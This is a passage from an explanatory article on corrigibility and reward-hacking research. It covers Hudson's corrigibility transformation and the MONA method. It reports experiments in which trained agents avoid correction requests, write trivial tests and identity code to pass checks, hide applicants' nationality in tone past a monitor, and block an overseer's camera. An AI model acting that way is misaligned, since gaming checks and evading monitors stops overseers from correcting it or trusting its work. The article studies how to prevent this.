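| Unable to refuse | 0 | 0 | 63 |

Since the tile sends a request only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every request. When the proper tile was off, they reached the goal in every run.

The 128 bonus failed for a different reason from the others. The reward for shutting down was four times the reward for reaching the goal, so the best policy was to step onto the tile repeatedly until a request came. The agents didn't learn this, perhaps because they had first practised on routes where they always refused. The transformed agents had the same practice, but they could receive their bonus on every step instead of only on one tile. The comparison therefore reflects how easy each reward is to learn from, as well as which behaviour is best under it.

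The second experiment tested a change of goal. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. If it picks an unripe fruit that someone is supervising, it usually gets a request to update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. The table shows the percentage of test grids in which the agent accepted an update at each fruit density.

| Agent | 60% of tiles | 40% of tiles | 20% of tiles |
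|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed | 98 | 98 | 95 |
| Standard | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus of 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus of 64 | 96 | 88 | 74 |
| Unable to refuse | 30 | 48 | 65 |

The agents with a bonus of 64 often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for supervised fruit. The agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. They picked fewer than one per grid, compared with about eight for the standard agents, and about a third less ripe fruit. In both experiments, the agent had a reason to prevent the request when it couldn't refuse, but not when it could refuse without penalty.

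These are small grids, and the 2025 paper includes no test on language models. The 2026 version, published at a machine learning conference and also titled *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds a test on language models that write code. It reports that the models accepted shutdown and changes of goal while still performing well. The researchers applied the transformation through the prompt, so the test shows that models can follow such a goal when it is described to them, but it did not test whether training would instil it.

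### Successors and other limits

The basic transformation doesn't stop an agent from building a helper that nobody can switch off. If the original goal favours such a helper, so does Q. Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse updates to itself and to every agent it creates, then rewards it as if it had refused them all, so an update to a helper no longer counts as a loss. A helper that can be switched off may still take more resources to build, so the extension also penalizes building one that can't, by more than the agent could gain from it.

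The penalty requires a definition of "creating an agent", the same difficulty that Armstrong's rolling boulder raised for AUP. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* suggests that a complete definition probably doesn't exist, but that a trained model might learn to recognise typical cases. The post also describes it as a major limitation that the method relies on causal decision theory, which requires the agent to choose actions by what they cause, not by what choosing them would be evidence for.

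Hudson adds that an agent can do permanent damage before anyone asks it to stop, and that accepting updates helps only if people know what to change.

### MONA: an overseer's approval in place of future reward

MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Its target is what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps to work. On each step, the agent maximises

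r(s,a) + approval(s,a)

where r is the immediate reward and the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing what it leads to.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. They tested MONA on two language-model tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, and on a gridworld.

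The model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code that has to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, not on how much they cover, and counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Under ordinary training, the code's reward also reinforces tests that are easy to pass. After about 500 steps of this training, a model asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on hidden tests.

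In the loan task, the model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that uses only cash flow can average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model earned about that much. The ordinary model earned more by describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant had the nationality that the data marked for rejection. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never applied the penalty.

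**Blocking a camera.** An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box pushed in, so a camera ends the run when it sees the first one go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. The overseer's approval came from the value function of a policy that pushes in only one. With a neural network, the agent blocked the camera 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. The agent trained with MONA never blocked it and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also retrained an agent that started out always blocking the camera.

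In the two language-model tasks, both training methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far back each reward counted. The camera test is less demanding because its approval was calculated from the behaviour the designer wanted.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that detects each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge. A longer plan can also succeed by accident if each of its steps looks good by itself.

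### When a better forecast brings the hack back

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the exact optimal value of the next state, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. They present this as evidence that looking one step ahead need not limit performance. But the agent may have been hacking that original reward.

In the camera grid, suppose pushing in one box takes 5 steps, for a return of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and blocking the camera before pushing in both takes 15, for a return of 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. An exact forecast of this reward assigns a higher value to moving a box towards the camera, so the one-step agent blocks the camera. MONA is safer than ordinary training only where the overseer's forecast differs from the true value under a faulty reward.

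The loan task shows how this can happen unintentionally. In one version, a separate, fixed copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The model being trained learned, again, to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the predicted reward was high.

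Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing the approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone. Farquhar and colleagues prefer a slightly less strict method, in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. In the method that depends most on results, the overseer plays out the whole run and bases the approval on the final reward, which is the same as ordinary training.

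### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent can do better than the policy used to compute its approval. Suppose the overseer knows only a policy that leaves the room by the side door, and so values the room at 3. The agent still takes the front door, because it gives an immediate reward of 5. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the value function of some policy, the agent does at least as well as that policy from every state.

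An agent trained with MONA can't learn a plan whose early steps look bad to the overseer. The paper's example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. A MONA overseer would have rated the move poorly, and the later win would not have counted towards its reward. In Go this is purely a disadvantage, because winning is exactly what the designer wants. When the reward may be faulty, a plan that earns a high reward but that people can't understand could be either a discovery or a hack, and MONA keeps the agent from learning either. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because people could usually detect and fix those systems' mistakes.

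A compromise is to let the agent optimise over several steps before the approval takes over. In the camera grid, a longer horizon made up for inaccurate approval, but a horizon that was too long brought back the hack. Looking further ahead can also hurt performance on the task itself. In a small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because the path that looks better after two steps ends badly.

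In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval in the camera grid with a learned one. The learned approval was the probability of intended behaviour minus the probability of hacking, each estimated by a simple classifier. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. An agent that rarely finishes anything has little chance to hack, so this result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

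### Whose forecast the agent gets

Hudson's method rewards the AI using its own forecast of value, while Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, uses a person's forecast, so the agents behave differently in the same situation. In the camera grid, Hudson's transformed agent would learn from experience that blocking the camera increases its reward, and would do it. It would stop as soon as someone asked, but someone would have to notice first. A MONA agent has no reason to block the camera even if nobody would notice, as long as the overseer sees no benefit in moving a box there. It would also leave its off-switch alone, unless unplugging it earned an immediate reward or the overseer approved.

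The two forecasts also differ in whether results correct them. If the AI's critic overrates the side door at 6, the agent takes it and earns 3, and the critic can then lower its forecast. If a MONA overseer makes the same mistake, the agent keeps taking the side door. Letting results correct the overseer would fix this but also move the approval towards the end of the scale where hacks return.

An agent can try to influence either forecaster. Under Hudson's timing, the agent gains nothing by changing the critic, because it receives the reward before its action has any effect. A MONA agent can't gain from influencing later approvals, but it can gain by making its current action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain its action before the overseer rates it, but warn that such explanations make these single-step hacks more likely.

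*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case where actions can corrupt the feedback itself. In its method, the overseer rates an action drawn separately from the one the agent carries out. If the agent's action tampers with the ratings and adds 10 to all of them, the extra 10 goes to whichever action the overseer is rating, so it works like a baseline and favours no action on average. The method wouldn't help against a persuasive explanation that raises the rating of one particular action.

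*Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* notes that a person could also supply the forecasts for the corrigibility transformation, though this would make the agent meaningfully less capable. The agent would then accept correction and would have no reason to learn hacks that the person can't foresee, but it also couldn't learn unforeseen good strategies like AlphaGo's Move 37.
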